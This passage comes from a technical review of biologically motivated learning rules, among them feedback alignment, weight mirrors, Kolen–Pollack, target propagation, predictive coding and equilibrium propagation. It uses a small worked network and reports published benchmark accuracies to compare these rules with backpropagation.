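*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) tested feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation, a related method, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lillicrap and Hinton, two of the field's leading advocates, helped run the test, which changed expectations. Some versions came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, feedback alignment reached a top-1 accuracy of 6.9 percent, against 28.6 percent for backpropagation in the same network, and no form of target propagation exceeded 2 percent. Direct feedback alignment could not be tested because its feedback matrices did not fit in the graphics processor's 16 gigabytes of memory.

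Backpropagation itself scored low because of the type of network. Bartunov and colleagues avoided convolutional networks, whose shared weights would require many neurons in a brain to keep identical synapses. They instead used locally connected networks, which have separate weights at each position and take so much memory that they had to be small. They also chose architectures that suited target propagation, and considered it premature to conclude that the method could never work on ImageNet.

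Feedback alignment still performed poorly in a standard convolutional network. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and got 9.5 percent accuracy with feedback alignment and 66.9 percent with backpropagation. Using backpropagation for the last layer only, so that the layers below it received a correct error to start from, raised feedback alignment's accuracy to 27.0 percent.

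Refinetti and colleagues attribute the trouble with convolutions to the structure of convolutional layers. Written out as a full matrix, such a layer is mostly zeros, with the same few numbers repeated across its rows. A random feedback matrix lacks this pattern, so the layer cannot align with it, whatever its weights. This argument applies most directly to direct feedback alignment. In Xiao's experiments, alignment failed even though the random feedback was itself convolutional, so the structure of the layers cannot be the only cause.

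Depth is another difficulty. In ordinary feedback alignment, the error reaches each layer through every later feedback matrix, and the mismatches with the forward weights add up. In direct feedback alignment, one matrix replaces the feedback path through all the later layers. A hidden unit's effect on the output depends on which later units are active, so it differs from image to image, but the matrix is the same for every image.

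A network can also appear to learn by these rules when its deep layers have learned nothing useful. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) trained a small residual network (one in which each block adds its output to its input) on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 60.7 percent accuracy, feedback alignment 34.5 percent and direct feedback alignment 29.7 percent. The same network reached 34.9 percent with its blocks frozen at random weights and only the input and output stages trained. The feedback methods still showed the usual evidence of success, with accuracy well above chance and a positive average cosine with the backpropagation gradient.

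In a deeper version of the network, feedback alignment's cosine was 0.95 in the last block and 0.01 in the first, so the average came almost entirely from the last block. With direct feedback alignment, the activities in that network grew about a million times larger during training. The true gradient in the deeper layers became so small that the cosine was measured against rounding noise. Hao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cosine for every layer and including a frozen network as a baseline, which few earlier studies of feedback alignment did.

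### Repairs that give the feedback more information

Most later methods improve on random feedback by making the feedback connections depend on the forward weights. Each should be judged by whether it does this without copying those weights.

#### Sign symmetry

The simplest repair, sign symmetry, gives each return weight the sign of its forward weight but a fixed size. Qianli Liao and colleagues proposed it in *How Important is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?* (2015). In the worked network with a return weight of +1, w1 changes by +1 instead of +2. Xiao and colleagues used sign symmetry to train a ResNet-18 to 62.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, 4.8 points below backpropagation. With the older AlexNet, sign symmetry was slightly ahead, at 52.4 percent to 50.9 percent. Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott also found, in *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (2018), that matching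 signs made performance competitive with backpropagation.

Sign symmetry reduces weight transport to one bit per connection but does not remove it. In Xiao's experiments, the computer copied the current signs at every step. A brain might avoid this copying if chemical signals guided forward and return connections of matching sign into place during development. Dale's law would help because it fixes the sign of each neuron's output, but the signs would then have to stay the same throughout learning.

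*Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that obeys Dale's law, with separate excitatory and inhibitory streams and no negative weights. Each hidden unit receives the error of one output, assigned in rotation, so there is no feedback matrix. The network reached 61.7 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.1 percent for direct feedback alignment without Dale's law, and needed about four times as many parameters. On MNIST the gap was 0.9 points. The same kind of rule did better than backpropagation at controlling one simulated robot, but worse on a more open-ended exploration game.

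#### Weight mirrors and the Kolen–Pollack method

Return connections can also learn the forward weights from activity alone. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes a circuit that does this, called a weight mirror. The network alternates between ordinary learning and a mirror mode, in which one layer fires at random and the next layer responds. Each return connection then changes by Hebb's rule.

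Suppose the hidden unit in the worked network emits random values of +1 and −1. The output is then 2 or −2, so the product of the two activities is always 2. The return connection gradually moves toward a positive multiple of 2, while steady decay erases its initial value of −0.3. With many units, each return connection becomes proportional to its own forward weight, because the effects of the other units' random activities cancel out on average.

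A second method uses the fact that two weights become equal if they receive identical changes and decay at the same rate. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack observed this in 1994. If w2 starts at 2 and the return weight starts at −0.3, they differ by 2.3. With a decay of 1 percent per step, the difference shrinks to about 0.015 after 500 steps, whatever changes learning makes to both weights, as long as each receives the same ones.

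Weight mirrors and the Kolen–Pollack method nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. In a ResNet-50, they reached 76.6 and 76.1 percent accuracy, compared with 77.1 percent for backpropagation, 66.2 percent for sign symmetry and 1.1 percent for feedback alignment. Weight mirrors kept the angle between the forward and return weights below 12 degrees in every layer, but small mismatches accumulated, so the angle between the error signals and those backpropagation would compute grew to as much as 25 degrees in the early layers.

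These results are the best evidence that learning on ImageNet does not require weight transport. It is less certain that a brain could use either method. The Kolen–Pollack method seems to require copying weight changes instead of weights, a condition that *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) calls "clearly as biologically suspect as exact weight symmetry". Akrout and colleagues propose a circuit in which each synapse computes its own change from the activities it receives, so nothing is copied, but the two pathways need matching learning rates and decay. The weight mirror needs a separate mode, perhaps during sleep, and feedback neurons that accurately reproduce the activity of their forward partners. The networks in these tests were also convolutional, so they still relied on identical weights at different positions in the image.

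#### Matching a product or an overall effect

In all these repairs, each return connection has to match a particular forward connection. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) removes this requirement with product feedback alignment. The error passes through an additional group of neurons, and so through two sets of connections in a row. The forward weights align with the product of the two sets. In the worked network, return strengths of 0.5 and 4 would multiply to 2, although neither equals w2. The method closely approximates backpropagation, but it needs the extra neurons, and the return path as a whole must still match the forward weights.

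Direct feedback needs a different method because each of its matrices has to represent all the later layers at once. The correct matrix is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each hidden activity changes slightly. Forward passes alone are enough to estimate it. In the worked network, raising the hidden activity by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, so the feedback weight should move toward 2. Paul Caillon and colleagues presented a method based on this idea, called GrAPE, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It adjusts the feedback matrices using derivatives calculated during the forward pass.

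Estimating the Jacobian avoids copying weights backward. The estimates are noisy when many units vary at once, but they can still improve on fixed random feedback. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested an earlier method of this type, forward direct feedback alignment, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 divided into 16 modules. It reached 77.4 percent accuracy, compared with 60.6 percent for fixed random feedback and 92.2 percent for backpropagation.

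#### Nonlinear direct feedback alignment

A learned matrix is still the same for every image. In October 2026 Lin and colleagues replaced it with a small helper network attached to each module, which learns to predict the correct label from the module's activities. The helper network's Jacobian serves as the feedback, so the feedback changes with the image. Using a helper network and training it both raised accuracy. With a ResNet-32 in four modules on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72.7 percent with fixed random matrices, 73.8 percent with learned matrices, 76.0 percent with fixed helper networks and 85.4 percent with learned helper networks.

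On ImageNet, the nonlinear version reached 61.3 percent accuracy with a ResNet-32, compared with 44.2 percent for direct feedback alignment and 69.2 percent for backpropagation. With ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, it reached 66.3 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for direct feedback alignment and 73.6 percent for backpropagation. Direct feedback alignment has successfully trained some other transformers, however, including language models.

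These figures do not show that a network can learn ImageNet without weight transport. The method removes the long backward chain between modules, but ordinary backpropagation still trains the layers inside each module. The helper networks also send errors back through their own transposed weights, both to train themselves and to produce the feedback. The networks had only three modules, and on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.4 to 81.5 percent when the number of modules rose from four to 16.

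The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for the main methods. Each row has its own backpropagation figure for comparison, because the networks and training settings differ between rows.

| Method | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Locally connected | 6.9% | 28.6% | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 9.5% | 66.9% | Xiao and colleagues |
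| Sign symmetry | ResNet-18 | 62.1% | 66.9% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sign symmetry | ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 77.1% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Weight mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Direct feedback alignment, 3 modules | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment, 3 modules | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |

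### Target propagation and dendritic errors

Target propagation sends back a desired activity for each layer instead of an error. Each return connection learns to undo the forward computation. In the worked network, the forward weight w2 doubles the hidden activity, so the return connection should halve the output. An output target of 2 then becomes a hidden target of 1, and w1 changes to raise the hidden activity from 0.5 toward 1. The return weight is 0.5, not a copy of w2, so there is no weight transport. Difference target propagation corrects for an imperfect inverse by using it only to compute a change, which is added to the current hidden activity. If the return weight were 0.4, raising the output from 1 to 2 would require a hidden target of 0.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 0.9. Classification is difficult for target propagation because a label contains very little information. An inverse that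 starts from only the label "dog" gives the same hidden target for every picture of a dog. The original form of difference target propagation avoided this by using a gradient to set the target for the last hidden layer, and Bartunov and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed it. *Forward Target Propagation* (As-Saquib, Abeer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that sends the target to the first hidden layer through a fixed random matrix and then forward through the ordinary weights. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it reached 56.3 percent accuracy, against 52.8 percent for difference target propagation and 64.9 percent for backpropagation.

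Dendritic rules place a neuron's error in the apical branches of pyramidal neurons, apart from the forward input. In a model that João Sacramento and colleagues published in 2018, nearby inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that normally arrives at these branches. If the network in the worked example has an output of 1 and a return weight of b, the inhibitory neurons learn to cancel a signal of b. When a teaching signal moves the output to 1.1, the feedback becomes 1.1 × b, and the uncancelled 0.1 × b is the hidden unit's error. Bartunov and colleagues single out this model as an exception to the usual need for separate forward and backward phases. The dendrites do not determine b, so a dendritic model still needs either random feedback, with the limits of feedback alignment, or a way for the return connections to learn.

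## Predictive coding: adjusting activities before weights

In the dendritic model, inhibitory neurons cancel the feedback that normally arrives, and what remains is the error. Predictive coding builds a whole network on this kind of subtraction. It began as a theory of perception. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each level of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the level below it, closer to the eye, and that the lower level passes up only what the prediction missed. This would explain why some neurons there respond strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so a long bar is easy to predict from its surroundings and leaves little error to signal.

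According to the theory, both neurons and synapses change to improve these predictions (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025, *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*). In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that the same scheme could train a network on labelled examples. For classification, the predictions usually run from the input toward the output, the reverse of Rao and Ballard's direction.

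### The energy and the training step

In an ordinary network, the layer before fixes each layer's activity. In a predictive coding network, the activity xₖ of layer k can differ from the value that the previous layer predicts for it. The difference is the layer's prediction error:

εₖ = xₖ − Wₖ σ(xₖ₋₁)

The energy is half the sum of the squared errors over all layers:

E = ½ Σₖ ‖εₖ‖²

If nothing holds the output in place, every layer can match its prediction exactly and the energy falls to zero. The network then gives the same answer as an ordinary network with the same weights. Training begins by clamping the output to the target, which usually makes zero energy impossible. The hidden activities then relax, moving in small steps of size γ that lower the energy:

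change in xₖ = γ (−εₖ + σ′(xₖ) ⊙ Wₖ₊₁ᵀ εₖ₊₁)

The first term pulls a layer toward the prediction it receives, and the second pulls it toward whatever would improve its own prediction of the next layer. Once the activities settle, each weight changes by the error at its receiving end times the signal at its sending end:

change in Wₖ = η εₖ σ(xₖ₋₁)ᵀ

In the worked network, the input is fixed at 1 and the output at its target of 2, and only the hidden activity h can move. The energy is ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)². The first term is smallest when h is 0.5, the value predicted from the input, and the second is smallest when h is 1, the value that would produce the right output. With a step size of 0.1, h moves from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and it settles at 0.9. The hidden error is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the output error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Before scaling by the learning rate, the change to w1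 is 0.4 × 1 = +0.4 and the change to w2 is 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.18.

Backpropagation would change them by +2 and +0.5. The ratio between the two changes is about 2.2 for predictive coding and 4 for backpropagation, so no choice of learning rate makes the rules agree here. A result in the doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) explains the difference. In a linear network, the energy after relaxation equals the ordinary loss rescaled by a factor that depends on the weights. In this example, the loss of 0.5 is divided by 1 + w2², which is 5, giving the settled energy of 0.1. Raising w2 lowers this energy both by bringing the output closer to the target and by increasing the divisor. Of predictive coding's +0.18 change to w2, 0.1 is a fifth of backpropagation's change and 0.08 comes from the divisor.

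The relaxation carries the output error back through w2, so weight transport remains a problem. Weight decay could make the forward and feedback weights converge, as in the Kolen–Pollack method.

### Prospective configuration

For years, researchers treated the shift in hidden activity as an unwanted side effect of sending errors through a biological network. They kept the shift very small so that the weight changes would match those of backpropagation. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the shift is why the method learns well. On their account, the activities first settle into the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent. They call this prospective configuration and propose that the brain learns this way.

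In the worked network, with a learning rate of 1, w1 becomes 0.9 and w2 becomes 2.18. The same input will therefore next time produce the hidden activity of 0.9 that the relaxation found, and the output will be 0.9 × 2.18 = 1.96, close to the target of 2. Backpropagation at the same learning rate overshot to 6.25, but at a learning rate of 0.2 it would have reached 1.89, so most of the difference comes from the step size.

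The more important claim is about interference, where learning one thing damages another. Song and colleagues use the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should learn to expect the sound less, but still expect the smell as much as before. Their smallest network for this example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, one for the sound and one for the smell. Every weight is 1, so both outputs start at 1. The target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

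Suppose the units are linear and the learning rate is 0.2, the rate Song and colleagues used. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from it to the sound output, both from 1 to 0.8. The sound output falls to 0.64, but the smell output also falls, to 0.8, because it depends on the same hidden unit. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles at two thirds. The smell output would then be too low, which creates a positive error, and the weight to the smell output rises to compensate. The sound output falls to 0.85 and the smell output only to 0.97. The unwanted fall in the smell output is 17 percent of the intended fall in the sound output, compared with 56 percent for backpropagation.

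Song and colleagues measure interference using target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the direction of the target. A value of 1 means the outputs move straight toward the target. In random linear networks with 64 units per layer and up to 25 layers of weights, alignment fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under predictive coding.

Song and colleagues then tested whether less interference improves learning. Most of these tests used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing in ten classes, and four-layer networks with 32 units in each hidden layer. When the weights changed after every image, as they would have to in an animal, predictive coding reached a lower test error than backpropagation. It also did better when two five-class tasks alternated every four updates, when the meanings of half the outputs were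 reshuffled at intervals, and when there were few training images. On three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it earned more reward. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, so a poor choice of rate for backpropagation doesn't explain the results.

Song and colleagues deliberately used small networks, because large ones exceed 95 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under either rule, which is too high to reveal a difference between them. The advantage might therefore disappear in networks with more capacity than the task needs. The largest test was a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, in which predictive coding again did better. To save time, it updated its weights at each of 16 relaxation steps instead of waiting for the activities to settle. For comparison, backpropagation also made 16 updates on each batch of images, which is not normal practice.

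Song and colleagues also compared the rules with human behaviour in an experiment where people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the opposite way when it was red. After training, a single trial that paired the "blue" push with a red background changed how people moved when the background was blue again. A predictive coding network with six connections reproduced this. The push activated the hidden unit for the blue context, so the weights leading out of that unit could change. Under backpropagation the unit stayed inactive, so its outgoing weights did not change. This is evidence that feedback alters activity in the brain before learning. Other rules also let feedback change hidden activity first, so the result doesn't show that the brain uses predictive coding in particular.

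### Why depth was an obstacle

Predictive coding worked well in shallow networks, but adding layers made it worse. Qi and colleagues trained VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. As the number of layers rose from five to seven to ten, accuracy with backpropagation rose from 89.4 to 89.9 to 92.2 percent, while accuracy with predictive coding fell from 88.0 to 84.6 to 72.8 percent. Nearly all of the energy in the predictive coding networks stayed in the layers closest to the label.

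In *ePC*, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) traced this to the relaxation. Simulations usually start with an ordinary forward pass, so at first only the output has an error. The error can move back one layer per step, and each move multiplies it by the step size γ. With a step size of 0.1, it is a tenth as large one layer back and a hundred-thousandth as large five layers back. Standard 32-bit arithmetic ignores an addition about 100 million times smaller than the number it is added to, so the first signal is lost after about eight layers at a step size of 0.1, or four at 0.01.

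More of the error arrives with further steps. In a simplified model that holds the predictions fixed, the error i layers back after t steps is proportional to

(t choose i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ

At a step size of 0.1, the error five layers back from the output is 0.001 percent of the original output error after five steps and about 18 percent after 50. If the simulation stops too early, the signal doesn't reach the first layers. In 20-layer nonlinear networks trained on MNIST, Goemaere and colleagues needed more than 100,000 steps for the activities to settle. They also note that examples the network already classifies well produce small output errors, which fade even sooner, so the early layers might learn mainly from difficult or mislabelled examples.

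*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) describes the slow relaxation geometrically. As a function of the activities, the energy forms a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The step size must be small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction, which makes progress along the flattest direction very slow. The number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a chain of single linear units with every weight equal to 1, the paper's formula for the curvature gives a condition number of 3 with two hidden units, about 48 with ten and about 4,100 with a hundred.

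Innocenti and colleagues found that width and training also make the problem worse. Because the valley floor is so flat, activities that have almost stopped moving may still be far from their settled values. Song and colleagues reported that the advantage of prospective configuration grew with depth, up to 15 layers, but they ran relaxation for at most 128 steps and often stopped at about 60, so the deeper networks may not have settled. Goemaere and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether the reported benefits come from predictive coding or from the poor transmission of its errors.

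### Training deeper networks

Innocenti and colleagues got to 128 layers by using residual networks and Depth-μP, a scaling scheme developed for backpropagation. It keeps activities from exploding or vanishing as they pass through many layers. All weights start as random numbers with a variance of 1, and each hidden layer's contribution is divided by the square root of the width times the depth, which is about 256 for 128 layers of 512 units.

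With this scaling, the 128-layer network reached about 98 percent accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89 percent on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15. It needed only as many relaxation steps as it had hidden layers. Learning rates tuned on an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers, so most of the tuning can be done on the smaller network. The scaling helped by starting the activities closer to where they would settle, although the relaxation was still ill-conditioned.

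These tasks are easy and do not require 128 layers, so the accuracy alone does not show that all the layers learned. Goemaere and colleagues rebuilt the network, followed the errors through a single training step, and found that more than 80 of the layers received no signal. In a residual network with careful scaling, untrained layers preserve most of their input, so about 40 trained layers could have produced the reported accuracy. Goemaere and colleagues examined only a freshly initialised network, but they expect the problem to grow during training as the output errors shrink.

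Qi and colleagues instead amplified the errors. Their method, spiking precision, divides a layer's error by the step size the first time a signal reaches that layer, which cancels the loss described above. They also changed the weight update to compare each settled activity with the prediction from the initial forward pass. In the worked network, this would make the output error 2 − 1 = 1, the same size as in backpropagation, instead of 0.2. They acknowledge that having to store the initial predictions until the update makes the method less biologically plausible.

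Together, these changes brought a ten-layer network to within 0.2 points of backpropagation on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues then trained a 15-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. This also required freezing the statistics that batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activities, collects during relaxation. A result on full-size ImageNet falls under equilibrium propagation rather than predictive coding.

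Goemaere and colleagues developed error-based predictive coding, which adjusts the errors directly and calculates the activities from them with a forward pass. In the worked network, the hidden activity is 0.5 + ε, where ε is the error, and the output is 2 × (0.5 + ε). The energy is lowest when ε is 0.4, which gives the same hidden activity of 0.9 as before. With more layers, every error affects the output directly, so a single backward pass can adjust all of them. Goemaere and colleagues proved that both versions have the same settled states. In a 20-layer linear network, the error-based version settled more than 100 times faster.

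The table compares test accuracies for the standard method, the modified versions and backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues took the standard method's ResNet-18 figures from an earlier benchmark because their own runs were unstable.

| Network and data | Standard predictive coding | Modified version | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 layers, CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 92.1% | 92.2% | Qi and colleagues |
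| VGG, 15 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 22.9% | 53.0% | 53.2% | Qi and colleagues |
| VGG, 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% | Goemaere and colleagues |
| VGG, 9 layers, CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% | Goemaere and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% | Goemaere and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.8% | 68.5% | 69.9% | Goemaere and colleagues |

The error-based version loses what made predictive coding attractive as a theory of the brain, because each relaxation step sends the output error back through the exact transposed weights, just as backpropagation does. Goemaere and colleagues present it as a tool for simulating predictive coding quickly and don't propose that a brain could run it.

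Its accuracies are also little evidence about prospective configuration, because the best settings kept the activities close to their starting values. In three of the four set-ups on MNIST, the best choice was four relaxation steps with a step size of 0.001. Those settings would move the hidden activity in the worked network from 0.5 to only about 0.508, far short of 0.9. The modified networks match backpropagation's accuracy mostly with settings that make them behave much like it. Goemaere and colleagues write that their experiments "consistently preferred hyperparameter configurations of approximate backpropagation".

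### The computing cost

Relaxation adds computation to every weight update. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder et al., 2026) counts the matrix multiplications that must run one after another. Backpropagation needs 2L − 1 for a network of L layers, and predictive coding needs 2T for T relaxation steps. Researchers typically use about five steps per layer, so a ten-layer network needs about 100 sequential multiplications with predictive coding, compared with 19 with backpropagation.

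Pinchetti and colleagues reduce the number of steps by starting the activities from a better guess. They group the training images by class and start each image's activities at the average settled activities of the previous images in its class. This made training up to five times faster than standard predictive coding, and they describe its efficiency as comparable to that of backpropagation.

By this count, the 128-layer network with 128 relaxation steps would take about as long to train as with backpropagation. But the count assumes that all the layers update at the same time. Current graphics processors and software do not run separate layers in parallel efficiently, so each relaxation step takes about as long as a pass through the whole network. Innocenti estimates that relaxation actually takes about a hundred times as long as backpropagation for networks of more than 100 layers. The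 error-based version is faster because it needs few steps. With four steps per update, it trained a four-layer network on MNIST in about ten minutes, compared with two to seven minutes for backpropagation.

In his October 2025 thesis, Innocenti considers whether predictive coding is more efficient or performs better than backpropagation. His short answer is "no", at least at large scale and on standard graphics processors. He developed the 128-layer method himself, so he had reason to hope for a different answer. His theory does predict faster learning when training starts near a flat region of the loss and uses plain gradient descent with small steps. But engineers already avoid such regions with residual connections and better optimizers, so little of that advantage would remain. He also considered it unknown whether predictive coding could train a standard transformer. The results on language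 models, later in this report, include a predictive-coding transformer.

Different hardware might change this conclusion. In a purpose-built analogue circuit, the activities would settle through the circuit's physics instead of by calculation. Nobody has yet built such a chip for predictive coding, but Goemaere and colleagues expect that one could perform the equivalent of millions of relaxation steps per second. Innocenti cautions that the ill-conditioning would remain, because it depends only on the network and its weights, although a chip might settle fast enough for it not to matter.

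## Equilibrium propagation: comparing a settled network with a slightly corrected one

Predictive coding usually clamps the output to the target, and in the worked network no learning rate made the resulting weight changes match those of backpropagation. If the output moves only slightly toward the target, the hidden activity also changes only slightly, and the weight changes, once scaled up, come close to backpropagation's. Equilibrium propagation relies on this. Scellier and Bengio introduced it in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) for networks whose activities settle by lowering an energy.

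Training on one example takes two phases. In the free phase, the input stays fixed and the network settles with no information about the target. Its output at that point is its answer. In the nudged phase, a weak force pulls the output toward the target and the network settles again, this time by lowering the total energy

F = E + β C

Here E is the network's own energy, C is the loss and β is the strength of the nudge. Each weight then changes by

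change in w = (η/β) × (∂E/∂w in the free state − ∂E/∂w in the nudged state)

This lowers the energy of the nudged state, which is slightly closer to the target, and raises the energy of the free state.

Scellier and Bengio used a version of the Hopfield network, a model in which every connection has the same strength in both directions. Its energy contains the term −w × (activity at one end) × (activity at the other), so the learning rule compares the product of the two activities in the free phase with their product in the nudged phase. If two units have activities of 0.5 and 0.4 in the free phase and 0.52 and 0.41 after a nudge of 0.1, the product rises from 0.2 to 0.2132, and the weight changes by 0.0132 / 0.1 = 0.132 before multiplying by the learning rate. The update applies Hebb's rule in the nudged phase and reverses it in the free phase.

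The same circuit runs both phases, so the network needs no separate circuit for errors. But, like backpropagation, it needs a memory of the first phase and a signal to start the second. It also needs connections to be equally strong in both directions, which is the weight transport problem again. Scellier and Bengio call this requirement "a troubling issue" from a biological point of view.

### Why the difference gives the gradient

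Scellier and Bengio proved that as β shrinks to zero, the rule becomes exact gradient descent on the loss measured at the free state. The theorem assumes that the energy is smooth and that the network settles completely at a point from which the energy rises in every direction.

The proof is short. Let G be the total energy after settling, which depends on the weights and on β. A slight increase in β changes G in two ways: it gives the loss more weight, and it shifts the activities. But the energy is flat at a minimum, so a small shift in the activities has no first-order effect, and the derivative of G with respect to β is simply C. For the same reason, the derivative of G with respect to a weight is ∂F/∂w with the activities held still. Since the order of differentiation does not matter,

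derivative of C with respect to w = derivative of ∂F/∂w with respect to β

At β = 0, the left side is the gradient of the loss. The right side is how fast ∂F/∂w changes as the nudge begins, which is what the two phases measure. The argument doesn't assume layers, so it applies to any system that settles to a minimum of an energy, including some physical circuits.

### The error from a finite nudge

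A computer or a circuit cannot use an infinitely small nudge, because the difference between the two states would vanish into rounding error or noise. The worked network shows what a finite nudge costs. The Hopfield energy does not suit it, since with linear units and a connection of strength 2 the hidden and output activities would excite each other without limit. With the predictive coding energy, the total energy is

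F = ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(y − 2h)² + ½β(y − 2)²

where h is the hidden activity and y the output. In the free phase h is 0.5, y is 1 and both prediction errors are zero, so only the nudged state contributes to the weight changes. A nudge of 0.01 moves h to 0.519 and y to 1.048. The hidden error is then 0.01905, and dividing it by the nudge gives a change to w1 of +1.905, where backpropagation gives +2.

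For any nudge β, the change to w1 is 2 / (1 + 5β), so the mistake is roughly proportional to β. A negative nudge pushes the output away from the target and makes the mistake in the opposite direction. Centred nudging settles the network once with +β and once with −β and compares the two states. The change to w1 is then 2 / (1 − 25β²), so the mistake is roughly proportional to β².

| Nudge | Change to w1 | Change to w2 |
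|---|---|---|
| +0.01 only | +1.905 | +0.494 |
| −0.01 only | +2.105 | +0.504 |
| Centred, ±0.01 | +2.005 | +0.499 |
| Backpropagation | +2 | +0.5 |

Centring helps only while the nudge is small. With a nudge of 0.1, positive nudging gives +1.33 and centred nudging gives +2.67, so both miss +2 by 0.67. With a nudge of −0.2, the push away from the target overcomes the network's own energy, and the activities never settle.

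*Energy-Based Learning Algorithms for Analog Computing* (Scellier, Ernoult and colleagues, 2023) proved that a finite nudge follows the exact gradient of a function slightly different from the true loss. This function is a lower bound on the true loss for a positive nudge and an upper bound for a negative one. In the worked network, the true loss is 0.5, the lower bound is 0.476 and the upper bound is 0.526. Reducing the upper bound eventually forces the loss down, but reducing the lower bound does not guarantee a lower loss. This fits the paper's experiments, in which negative nudging beat positive nudging by a large margin on most image tasks and centred nudging did best on the three hardest.

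*Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations* (Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) shows how to remove the error altogether. The method moves the nudge around a circle in the complex plane and computes the gradient from the resulting oscillation of the activities. In the worked network, any circle with a radius below 0.2 gives exactly +2. The method needs no separate phases, but the units' activation functions must extend smoothly to complex numbers, which rules out the ReLU.

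### Contrastive Hebbian learning and clamping

Contrastive Hebbian learning is an older method with nearly the same formula. It also subtracts the free-phase product of activities from a second product, but its second phase clamps the output to the target, which is in effect an infinitely strong nudge. The method follows the gradient of the clamped state's energy minus the free state's energy, which is not the loss. This energy difference can become negative if the two phases settle in different valleys of the energy, and learning then usually deteriorates. A small nudge avoids this because the second state stays close to the first.

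A weak clamp has a different effect from a weak nudge. Coupled learning, a method from physics, holds the output a fixed fraction of the way from the free answer to the target. When that fraction is very small, the weight changes in the worked network, divided by the fraction, are +0.4 and +0.1, a fifth of the backpropagation changes. Their direction is correct, but the factor of one fifth comes from 1 / (1 + w2²), so it varies with the weights.

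Because of this scaling, the weight changes do not follow the slope of any function. If they did, a slight increase in w2 would alter the change to w1 at the same rate as a slight increase in w1 alters the change to w2, since both rates would be the same second derivative. Here the first rate is −0.32 and the second is 0. With several outputs, the clamp can also shrink some combinations of errors more than others, which turns the weight changes away from the gradient. Scellier and colleagues showed that coupled learning does not in general descend any of the loss functions its inventors proposed. Nudging also lets the designer choose any loss for C, whereas clamping has no loss term to choose.

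### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Scellier and Bengio trained networks with up to three hidden layers on MNIST and reached test errors of 2 to 3 percent. The free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. They had to set a different learning rate for each layer, although the theory doesn't require this, and they suspected that incomplete settling was the reason.

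For several years the method did not work on anything harder. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to the error from one-sided nudging. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with only positive nudges had a test error of 86.6 percent, barely better than guessing. Choosing the sign of the nudge at random for each image lowered the average to 21.6 percent, but one run in five still failed. Centred nudging gave 12.5 percent, and 11.7 percent with a loss better suited to classification. Backpropagation through time reached 11.1 percent in the same network.

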